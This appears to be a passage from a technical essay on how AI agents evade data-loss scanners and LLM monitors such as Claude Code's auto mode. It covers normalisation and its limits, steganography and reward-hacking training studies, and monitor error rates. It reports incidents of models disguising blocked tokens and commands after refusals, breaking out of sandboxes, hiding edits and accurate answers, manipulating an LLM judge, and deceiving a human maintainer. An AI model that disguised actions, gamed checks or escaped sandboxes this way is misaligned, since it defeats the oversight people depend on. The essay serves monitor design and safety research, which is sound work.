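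Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested a semantic detector against rewritten worms. The detector searched for programs that find their own file and copy it elsewhere, as worms typically do. It recognised three worms in their original form but none of them after the researchers had rewritten them. The rewriting replaced fixed values, such as memory addresses, with calculations that always give the same result. Software that only reads the code has trouble working out that result, and the researchers built some of the calculations around a logic problem with no known efficient general solution. When they applied the rewriting to 774 ordinary Linux programs, only 11 crashed, but the code became more than three times as long on average.

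Pattern matching did slightly better than the semantic detector on the same worms. Two of four commercial scanners missed all three worms, but the other two each caught two, because their signatures included data that the rewriting had not changed. This was partly luck, since one of those scanners could no longer detect even the original worms after the researchers overwrote the relevant bytes.

Moser and colleagues concluded that detectors also need to observe programs as they run, because most of these disguises stop working then. An LLM monitor that reads a command before it runs has to infer the effect from the text, as their semantic detector did, so judging by effect does not by itself make a monitor immune to rewriting.

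### Normalisation and its costs

Normalisation means rewriting text into a standard form before applying the rules. For the card number, a normaliser could turn number words into digits and remove spaces, commas and hyphens. The original six-digit rule would then catch all 65,536 variants.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed normalisation as an answer to ambiguous traffic. Their normaliser sits in the path of incoming traffic and removes ambiguities before passing the packets on. The monitor and the receiving computer then get the same cleaned-up traffic and are less likely to interpret it differently.

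The *Normalization Tradeoffs* section of their paper describes the drawbacks. A normaliser has to keep track of unfinished connections, slows traffic down, and interferes with some legitimate uses. For example, each packet carries a counter that limits how many steps it can travel, and a monitor cannot determine whether a packet with a low count will reach its destination. Raising the count removes the doubt but breaks diagnostic tools that use low counts to map a route.

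*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies normalisation to AI agents. It checks each tool call against lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and network addresses. Its normaliser processes shell commands in two phases. The detection phase scans the command for signs of disguise, such as encoded characters or words broken up by unnecessary punctuation. The normalisation phase removes quotation marks and certain escape characters and fills in simple variables, so that the rules have a standard version to match. ClawGuard also combines the signs of disguise into a weighted score with four levels, from none to high. Commands rated medium or high require the user's approval.

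The score is necessary because the normalisation phase can undo only some of what the detection phase finds. Zhao and colleagues list no step that decodes encoded text, so ClawGuard passes such commands to a person instead of decoding them. Unlike the network normaliser, ClawGuard rewrites only the copy that its rules examine. The shell still runs the agent's version, minus any secrets that ClawGuard has removed. If the normaliser and the shell interpret that version differently, the command can still have an effect that the rules did not cover.

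A normaliser that decodes text must limit how many rounds of decoding it does, because decoded text may itself contain encoded text. If it tries five decoders at every stage, one string can produce 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 results after four stages, nearly all of them meaningless. It also cannot run the command to find out what a variable or file will contain, since the check is meant to stop harmful commands from running. For such reasons, *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a checker for agents' shell commands, promises only "bounded normalization, not full semantic recovery". A checker cannot decode encrypted text without the key. *Normalization Tradeoffs* concedes that if an attacker controls the computers at both ends of a connection, a monitor or normaliser can do little to stop them using encrypted or hidden channels.

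Normalisation also creates false alarms, because it discards differences that sometimes matter. Suppose a shop assistant writes "order 5821, 48 boxes". Removing the space and comma joins the two numbers into 582148, which matches the card rule and even passes the Luhn check. Decoding has a similar effect, because each additional way of reinterpreting harmless data is another chance to produce something that looks like a secret.

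ClawGuard's results give a rough idea of the burden. When Zhao and colleagues refused every action that needed approval, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance on ordinary tasks. With up to three approvals per task, agents kept 95.1%. These figures cover every reason for requesting approval, including unfamiliar network addresses, so they do not show how many interruptions the normaliser caused.

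### Content spread over several actions

Normalisation cannot recover information that is missing from the text it is given. If an agent sends "582" in one message and "148" in the next, normalising each message separately will not reveal the six-digit number. Agents also split work for ordinary reasons, often writing a program in one step and running it in another with a command that may contain only the program's name.

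Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can build up an unsafe command over several steps, and they give this as a reason to check tool calls rather than every piece of incoming text. That works if the agent assembles the command before acting, because the whole command then appears in one call, but not if each piece leaves in a separate call. To catch separate pieces, a checker would have to remember earlier actions and try combinations of them. This takes more memory and produces more accidental matches, since almost any six-digit number could be assembled from fragments of unrelated messages in a long session.

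Some harmful instructions need no disguise. One attack that succeeded against ClawGuard used an instruction worded like a company policy, which told the agent to skip the review of environmentally friendly websites and give them a high score. The instruction was in plain English, and it caused harm through a misleading review rather than a suspicious command.

### What rules can still do

Rules could also treat disguise itself as a warning sign. Cohen suggested in 1984 that events which are rare in normal use carry a lot of information, so a detector could raise an alarm once such events passed a threshold. Moser and colleagues considered flagging programs with obvious signs of rewriting, but noted that companies also disguise code to protect their intellectual property.

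The antivirus industry argued for a long time over whether to flag exepackers, which wrap a program in a layer that changes its appearance. Both malware and legitimate products use them. Szappanos (2007), in *Exepacker blacklisting*, reports that opinions at a testing workshop in Reykjavik varied widely. Some participants objected that detecting the wrapper gave no information about the program inside. Others were content to flag it because most packed programs were malicious. Still others wanted scanners to record the wrapper without raising an alarm, or to use it as one piece of evidence among several.

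Which side is right depends on how common the disguise is in harmless work. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and half of the harmful ones contain encoded text. If 2% of the harmless actions also contain it, a rule that flags encoding raises 50 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so its precision is about 2%. If only 0.01% of harmless actions contain encoded text, the rule raises about 10 false alarms, and precision rises to 83%. A rule against encoding would be a nuisance for an agent that handles email attachments, but could work well for one that only updates a calendar. Encoded text is stronger evidence of harm just after a scanner has blocked the plain version, as in the incident OpenAI reported.

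A rule can also avoid the problem by checking something other than the content, such as the destination. If an agent may send data only to its own company's servers, the checker can refuse any other destination, so it matters much less how a stolen key is disguised. ClawGuard implements such rules with lists of permitted and forbidden actions, and an action on neither list waits for the user. Checking destinations protects the data only if the checker identifies them correctly and outsiders cannot read the permitted servers.

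Many leaks involve no disguise. An agent that commits a configuration file by mistake leaves the key in its original form, and Cursor's redaction hides secrets that an agent simply prints. A scanner that stops these accidents is useful even if a determined agent could get past it.

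## Evidence that models evade detectors

An agent that can get past a scanner won't necessarily try to. In some published cases, a user or researcher asked for the disguise. In others, an agent came up with it partway through a task, after a check had refused the plain version. In some experiments, training rewarded a model for text that a detector would not flag. A model that can disguise a key on request may never do so otherwise, so we can infer little about one kind of case from another.

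### Disguise on request

The simplest test is to tell a model to avoid a word. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) applies this kind of test to the reasoning that models write before they answer or act, which developers increasingly monitor for signs of trouble. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the study used more than 14,000 tasks, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in the reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across more than 13 leading models, with most models below 10%. One model used a forbidden word several times and then acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning.

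OpenAI finds this reassuring because a model that cannot control its reasoning will have trouble hiding its plans there. But the same models scored between 37.8% and 69.3% when the instructions applied to their final answers. These higher scores are the relevant ones for pattern matching, because a secret scanner checks what an agent writes to a file or sends to a server, which is much closer to a final answer than to reasoning.

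*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) tested eight leading models on steganography, which means hiding information in text that appears to be about something else. Each model received an ordinary question, ten values to hide in the formatting of its answer, and two worked examples. Another model then rated each answer's suspiciousness from 1 to 10. Several combinations of model and hiding scheme encoded the values accurately and still scored 3 or lower.

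The models did far worse when they had to calculate the values while hiding them, for example by tracking a ball under five shuffled cups. They usually got the first few values right but did no better than chance on the rest. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the early values silently and then copied them into the text. The exception was a packing puzzle with many arbitrary choices, which gave the models more room to hide the values. On that puzzle, GPT-5.5 reached 92% accuracy on the hidden calculation, compared with 46% when it could not write anything down.

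An agent that leaks an access key only has to disguise the key, which is easier than hiding its reasoning, because it already has the key and has nothing to calculate. The difficulty of hidden reasoning therefore helps monitors that read an agent's reasoning, but it does little to help data-loss-prevention software, which has to recognise the key in an outgoing message.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a record in which the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging its task, and let it carry on from there. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often tried to disguise it. It did not start sabotage when given an ordinary research task. The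 testers did not ask the model to disguise its sabotage, but the record they supplied gave it a reason to.

### A blocked token at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI described a case in which nobody had asked the model to disguise its actions. The internal model was built to work on its own for very long periods and had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, someone asked it to solve a problem. The model found that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's software.

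A scanner blocked this attempt after detecting an authentication token in it. The model then disguised the token so that it never appeared whole. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

This case of disguise is unusually easy to interpret because the model had just tried the plain version and been refused, and it explained its purpose in comments. It did not try to hide that purpose from the user. Anyone who read the comments would have learned of the evasion immediately, but a scanner that searches for tokens would have ignored them.

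The case shows that a model has evaded a scanner's rule on its own initiative, but OpenAI does not report how often the model did this or whether the credential worked.

The model's persistence probably explains the behaviour better than any wish for secrecy. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In another task, the user had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on called for a public post on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so it could make the GitHub post, a step on which earlier models had given up. After such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built the trajectory monitor. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and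 publishing its account.

### Blocks and cover-ups in Anthropic's system card

Anthropic reported comparable behaviour in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report that accompanies the new model. The card describes an early version of the model that tried to start a process with elevated permissions, which are rights that ordinary programs lack. The reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode refused. The agent acknowledged that the refusal was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and auto mode refused that too.

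In both this incident and the OpenAI case, the disguise came after a refusal. Two incidents are too few to conclude that the LLM monitor succeeded where a scanner failed, especially since OpenAI does not say what its scanner did with the disguised token.

Other early versions hid their actions from people. One obtained the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its submitted answer should not be too accurate. Another found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, and took extra steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. A pattern-matching detector might have had nothing to find in either case, because the deception consisted of submitting a plausible number or leaving out a record.

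Attempts to get around restrictions were more common than cover-ups. They usually began when the model lacked access it needed for its task, or when an outage or software fault had stopped its normal commands from working. During outages of the classifier that approves commands, for example, the model sometimes encoded its commands to try to get them through, but this did not work. Anthropic found that the attempts it detected were never subtle and often failed.

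A few early model versions tried to influence a reader instead of avoiding a pattern. One was told to take only read-only actions but needed information that it could get only by posting a comment. It added a note to its command that falsely described the post as a rehearsal. When a check refused the command, the model called the command an accident. In fewer than ten cases, an early version inserted manipulative text for an LLM judge that had repeatedly rejected its code. Anthropic thinks this text was very unlikely to fool most language models.

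Anthropic concluded, with fair confidence, that the models were trying to complete their users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. However, when researchers examined the model's internal activity during the cover-ups, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. This suggests that an overeager agent can represent its own action as deceptive and still take it.

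### Four break-ins without concealment

In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic reported no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in its most serious incidents, four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded the company's users' data and deleted a user's account. Anthropic did find that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

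These runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so the models had plenty of time to hide their tracks, but they had less reason to. The exercises required hacking, and Anthropic ran them without its usual cybersecurity classifiers and without auto mode, which would have flagged much of the intended work. The models therefore did not face the kind of refusals that the other agents had faced when they disguised their actions.

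Anthropic partly filled this gap by calculating what auto mode would have refused and restarting the models from some of those points. The three models it tested reacted differently:

| Model | Share of actions auto mode would have refused | Usual reaction to a refusal |
|---|---:|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried similar actions and met further refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Stopped attacking the real company and continued exploring |
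| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Mythos 5 made only fairly simple changes to its actions, and Anthropic believes auto mode would have stopped it overall. The company ran too few of these tests to estimate how often the model would have succeeded. An agent may also change its actions simply because its first route was blocked, and Anthropic does not separate such cases from attempts to mislead the monitor.

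Mythos 5 also got past an LLM monitor that reads transcripts after a session, apparently without aiming to. In Anthropic's test, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's reasoning had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The misleading explanation had the same effect as disguising the actions.

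Mythos 5 may not have been fully candid. When Anthropic interrupted the recorded session to ask whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. A fully candid model would give the same answer in both conditions, though Anthropic considers the effect modest and the follow-up questions were artificial.

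The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in that test, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the agent used fake identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains a software project into accepting malicious code. Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment, but in this incident the same model used deception against a human reviewer.

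### Training against a list of forbidden strings

In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If a detector's alarm lowers the score, the model can score higher by behaving better or by misbehaving in the same way but in a form the detector misses. Training rewards both, so developers can teach evasion without intending to.

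In an influential 2025 study, Baker and colleagues tried to stop reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. They penalised the model when a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. The penalised reasoning disappeared from the chain of thought, but the reward hacking continued. Schulz and colleagues point out that this did not establish whether the model was still using the missing reasoning, because it might have stopped writing down reasoning it did not need.

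In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would evade a pattern-matching detector. The detector searched the model's reasoning for strings on a fixed list. The model gained points for a correct answer and lost points for each forbidden string, in tasks where it needed written reasoning to do well. The researchers never asked it to disguise anything.

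In the first task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. The list at first contained only one multiplication sign, and the model switched to writing the operation another way. The researchers expanded the list to seven strings, and then to about 70 that another language model had suggested. Each time, training led the model to a form that was not on the list. This is the problem of unlimited forms from the previous section, but here training found the variants, so no person had to think of them.

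The second task required the model to follow a coin through a series of flips and report which side ended up on top. The list contained the words for the two sides. If n is the number of forbidden strings, with some counting slightly less than others, the penalty was

p = 1 − e^(−0.075n)

With ten forbidden strings (n = 10), the penalty is 0.53, so a correct answer, worth 1 point, earns 0.47. The model could instead fill its reasoning with irrelevant text and guess. A wrong answer in the right format was worth 0.1, so guessing would earn 0.55 on average. Replacing the forbidden words with a code would keep the full point. Removing the last remaining string reduces the penalty the most, by 0.07, compared with about 0.04 for going from ten strings to nine. This pushes the model towards removing them all.

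In the run that succeeded, the model replaced the two words with a pair of letters and answered 98% of the questions correctly. To test whether it was using the letters, Skaf and colleagues started its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they inserted the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was therefore using the letters as a code to continue the forbidden reasoning.

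The third task tested whether a model could learn a general method of evasion. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in short stories believed, and lost points for writing certain characters' names. It soon began referring to those characters in other ways, and did the same for characters whose names appeared only in the test stories and had never been penalized. Its scores on the questions stayed roughly constant. It still used some names openly, at a level that balanced the penalty against the need to keep track of the characters.

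The evidence is limited. Only one of the three runs of the main coin experiment found a working code in six hours of training. The researchers also helped the model by introducing the penalties in stages and deducting 2 points for very short reasoning, which stopped it from avoiding the penalties by writing almost nothing. The models were small, and none called tools or handled credentials.

Schulz and colleagues add that a person could still easily follow the reasoning in these experiments. An LLM monitor presumably could too. They use "steganographic" only for reasoning that appears to be about another topic, while Skaf and colleagues also apply it to any reasoning that the model relies on and the given monitor misses. The disagreement matters less for pattern matching, since a secret scanner fails on both kinds of reasoning.

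Schulz and colleagues mostly failed when they tried to train models to hide their reasoning. A model with 35 billion parameters learned openly encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps, its hidden reasoning was still only 69% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%, though on the packing puzzle it reached 100% within about 20 steps. A much larger model learned to use a hiding scheme that the researchers had described to it, even though they rewarded only its final answer. Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed hidden reasoning in a model that a company has released.

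### Detectors that work before training and fail during it

More capable detectors do not remove the problem. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests. They penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating, and repeated each experiment ten times. One monitor was a much larger language model that read the code, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With each of these monitors, most runs still ended in cheating.

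How the model evaded each monitor depended on that monitor's weaknesses. With the LLM monitor, 29% of the cheating programs came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% without monitoring. With the probe, the model first exploited errors the probe had made from the start, and later changed its internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's score.

Wong and colleagues then built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing some at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real monitors, even though the real monitors were equally or more accurate before training. They attribute this to the model being unable to learn from random errors. If a monitor detects cheating nine times out of ten at random, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. But if the monitor always misses one kind of cheating,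 the model can use that kind every time and get the 3 points for passing the tests.

A fixed rule makes extremely predictable errors because it gives the same result for the same input. This makes it easy to test and repair, but it also means that a form of an action that it misses once will get through every time. A fixed rule is therefore a poor choice as a training penalty, though it may still be useful for checking finished work.

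Models did not always evade detection in these experiments. A probe trained on cheating from earlier runs largely suppressed the behaviour, although the model still learned to lower the probe's score when the training data came in a new order. Easier problems also reduced cheating, since the model could earn more points honestly. In some experiments, Wong and colleagues used better designs to return two other unwanted behaviours, flattering patients and inventing biographical facts, to their levels before training.

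A developer who trains a model against a detector can easily misread a drop in alarms, because alarms fall whether the model stops cheating or learns to hide it. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by writing in the answer to a visible test. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its answer, since cheating needs little thought. After training, the typical suspicion score was zero in all six runs with these monitors, but on hidden tests, the share of programs found to cheat ranged from 9% in one run to 94% in another. In the runs where most programs cheated, the model had learned to begin with generic planning and filler, which delayed the signs of cheating until after the part of the reasoning that the monitor checked.

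With three runs per monitor, the study cannot establish how often each outcome occurs, but it shows that a model can have a clean record on the detector used in training and still engage in almost any amount of bad behaviour. A developer would need a separate test, such as the study's hidden tests, to find out what the model had learned.

### Accidental pressure on reasoning

Developers sometimes apply this kind of pressure by mistake. OpenAI discovered in 2026 that some of the language models it used to grade attempts during training had been reading the chain of thought. If those graders gave lower scores because of what they read, training could have taught the models being graded to leave it out of their reasoning. The model in the token case revealed its purpose in its reasoning, so losing such statements would remove one of the best sources of evidence about evasion.

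OpenAI investigated and found no clear damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* summarises its case. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the trajectories used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking, and access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to its scores. The models' results also stayed fairly constant during the affected training on a monitorability test, which measures how well someone can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of this kind. OpenAI repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

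Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is that the tests might miss a narrow change. If the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader penalised it each time, training might remove those mentions without changing anything else, including the monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind.

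The risk depends largely on how little training pressure is enough to change a model's reasoning. In the example from Redwood's review, the grader would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in every million. The review gives a figure ten times too high, which somewhat overstates its example. But large companies' training runs are so big that even this share could exceed the amount of training in most academic experiments. OpenAI ran several experiments to test the effect of such pressure. All but one put more samples under pressure than the training of any affected released model had, and the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood's reviewer found this convincing for those properties, but not for rarer ones such as the mention of misaligned goals.

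Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring system and affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Mythos Preview also describes a training episode in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was considering how to hide certain actions from the grader, although its written reasoning showed no trace of this. Nothing links that episode to the error, but it is a reason for caution about treating harmless-looking reasoning as proof of good intentions.

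The findings from these accidents are compatible with those of Skaf and colleagues. In the coin experiment, the penalty applied to every attempt and targeted the words the model needed. The accidental grading covered a minority of attempts, and the reasoning had little effect on the scores, as far as OpenAI could measure. Strong, consistent pressure can produce evasion in small models, but weak pressure has had no visible effect in large ones. It is unknown how much pressure between these levels is needed to produce evasion.

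### How often agents do this

Published frequencies for real use are very low. Those in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview mostly concern early versions of the model that its staff used internally:

| Behaviour | Reported frequency | Final version |
|---|---:|---|
| Attempts to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions | Less common |
| Disallowed actions followed by attempts to hide them | Under 0.001% of interactions | No clear cases |
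| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Under 0.0002% of completions | No clear cases |
| Cover-ups found by automated monitoring | Under 1 in a million Claude Code transcripts | No clear cases |

These figures don't measure how often models evade detectors. Some categories include undisguised actions, and the units differ because a transcript can contain many completions. The totals also include much routine work in which no check refused anything. If a check refuses an action in 2,000 of a million interactions, and the agent disguises its next attempt in ten of those 2,000, the rate is 0.001% of all interactions but 0.5% of those with a refusal, and the second rate is the one someone needs when deciding whether to rely on a scanner.

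The counts also depend on which attempts Anthropic's monitoring could detect. Clumsy attempts are easier to detect than skilful ones, which may partly explain why Anthropic saw no subtle attempts among those it found. Such undercounting can be severe. In the later test, a monitor flagged only 1% of Mythos 5's actions during a real break-in. Frequencies also vary with the setting. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, at least five times the rate of attempts to circumvent restrictions in internal use, though the two figures do not cover quite the same behaviour.

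It is also unclear whether models have learned evasion as a general habit. The story experiment by Skaf and colleagues shows that an evasion method can extend to new names within the same kind of task. Zhou and Tao cite work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which hidden reasoning spread from one task to others, even though training had penalised only the outputs. But avoiding names in a story does not by itself show that a model has learned to disguise an access token, and neither experiment tested an agent that met a refusal partway through its work. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found no long-term strategy for evading oversight, which is consistent with agents improvising when something blocks them.

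Models also differ widely in how often they try to cross a boundary. Anthropic gave several models simulated tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15%, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These tests measured attempts to cross a boundary, whether disguised or not, but an agent that stops at the boundary has no need to disguise anything. An evasion rate measured on one model may therefore be badly wrong for its successor.

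## How language-model monitors judge actions

LLM monitors can often tell what a disguised command will do by reading it, because the command still has to work when it runs. They also try to judge whether the user wanted the action. Pattern matching can't determine this from the command alone, since the command to delete a branch is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or the agent decided on it independently.

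Claude Code's auto mode is a good example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. Interactive sessions on every plan have started in this mode since version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### From tool call to verdict

Auto mode sorts tool calls before a model reviews any of them. Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately, as does anything the user has chosen to always allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, since a developer can inspect them through version control. A separate language model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine, and tasks the agent hands to another agent.

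Users' own rules could easily undo this arrangement. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

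The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the classifier processes the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower second one.

Much of the classifier's prompt concerns how to work out an action's real effect. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should judge the program. It should treat several commands joined together as one action. Users can adjust the parts of the prompt that list trusted places, actions to block and exceptions. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It allows pushing to the session's own branch as an exception, but treats pushing straight to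 the main branch as bypassing review.

The classifier treats anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way round the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands control to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This also limits how many variations of a refused action the agent can try.

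### What the classifier may read

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. For example, an agent trying to delete a branch may write that the user implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branch belongs to the agent, and the classifier might accept the claim.

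Removing tool results protects the classifier from instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. The classifier often doesn't need those results. If the agent tries to follow a file's planted instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can refuse the request without seeing the file. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent when it finds suspicious instructions.

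The drawback is that the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent cancels one with a particular number. The agent may have taken that number from a reliable search result or guessed it, and the tool call looks the same in both cases.

Anthropic also tested other inputs and found that the classifier caught fewer overeager actions when given the agent's prose and the tool results as well. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked things users had plainly requested. The later break-in by Claude Mythos 5 supports leaving out the agent's prose, because a different monitor flagged far more of that model's actions once Anthropic removed the reasoning.

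Since then, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts about its surroundings that do not depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Before a push, software checks whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unfinished work, the classifier receives a list of the changes at risk. In the payment example, the classifier could now detect that the push was going to a public repository. But if the key never appeared in a tool call, the classifier would still have to infer from the configuration file's name that the file might contain a key.

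### What the second stage gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic reported the classifier's errors after each stage, on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage's reasoning cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage had flagged, but it also reversed some correct decisions. Of the harmful actions that the first stage had caught, it released about 4% of the data leaks and about 11% of the overeager actions, in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

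The figures for overeager actions are very uncertain. The 17% miss rate is nine misses in 52 cases, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The stages differ by five or six actions. For the 1,000 leaks, the same calculation gives a much narrower interval of about 4% to 7%.

The classifier missed a smaller share of the synthetic leaks, many of which used obfuscation, than of the overeager actions, which the agents had no particular reason to disguise. This suggests that disguise was not the classifier's main difficulty, although the leaks were synthetic and Anthropic does not give a separate rate for the obfuscated ones.

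In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but mistook something the user had said for permission. A model that was better at decoding commands would therefore have made most of the same mistakes. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed set of changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history, and approving one action does not approve all similar ones. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt to correct this but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

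### People and auto mode on the same commands

Whether an 11% miss rate is good depends on what the monitor replaces. Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human approval in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default on several plans. A research company had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

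Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode missed. Adding the testers as a second check would therefore have caught only those 6. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

These testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers guarding their own data might do better. The commands were clearly dangerous, so 89% is a poor guide to ambiguous cases. The comparison also leaves out false alarms.

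Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the work they were doing.

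Apollo Research tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave some of the successful attacks to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mostly by adding the facts about repositories described above. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic. It caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

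Anthropic published all these figures about its own product, although outside companies ran the tester study and built the attacks. Researchers with no stake in auto mode have found much higher miss rates.

### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests where the user's aim is clear but the limits of the agent's permission are not. They report a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). According to Machine Heart's account of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the 128 prompts covered four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out files left by earlier builds. The researchers varied how precisely the user named the target, how many things the action could affect and how risky the setting was.

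Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks, and the researchers scored the 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode blocked 27 of them. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

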